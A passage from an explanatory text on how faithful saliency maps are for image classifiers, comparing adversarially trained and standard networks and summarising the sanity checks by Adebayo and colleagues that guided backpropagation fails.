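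Adversarial training changed the maps' faithfulness much less than it changed participants' ratings. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained network's maps were slightly less faithful than the standard network's, although participants liked them far better. The trust ratings are also a reason for caution, because the adversarially trained network's maps made people more willing to trust its classifications even though the training had lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points on both datasets.

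The ROAD values come from 1,000 images and the ratings from 20, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. ROAD is only one way to define faithfulness, and adversarially trained networks did clearly better on DiffROAR, the test that retrains networks on selected pixels. But people can't have based their ratings on faithfulness, because a map alone doesn't show what the network would do if the highlighted pixels changed.

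### Why a convincing map need not be faithful

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reflects almost nothing that the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these but can't learn any real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

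Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the ReLU units, failed the first completely. Its maps traced the object clearly but stayed the same when the researchers randomised the weights. In the second test, its maps for a network trained on shuffled labels still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network or training, produced similar pictures. Someone who judged these maps by how well they outlined the object would have approved of an explanation that had little to do with the network's decision.

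When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible in the resulting map even after they had randomised several blocks of an ImageNet network. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar to the original. But the signed values lost almost all correlation with the original as soon as the top layers were random, so the map no longer had the signs needed to turn it into an edit.

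Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, showing that a map depends on the network's weights and on the labels, but not that the brightest pixels matter most to the decision. The tests could still rule out the simple explanation that robust gradients appeal to people because of outlines that have nothing to do with the classes. Researchers could adversarially train one network on correct labels and another on shuffled ones, then ask people to rate the gradients of both. The explanation would hold if people liked the maps from shuffled labels just as much.

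A gradient map can be faithful to the network even if people don't like it. The noisy gradients of standard networks pass the sanity checks, and Ilyas and colleagues trained working classifiers on image changes built from such gradients. These gradients accurately describe patterns that the network responds to but people can't see.
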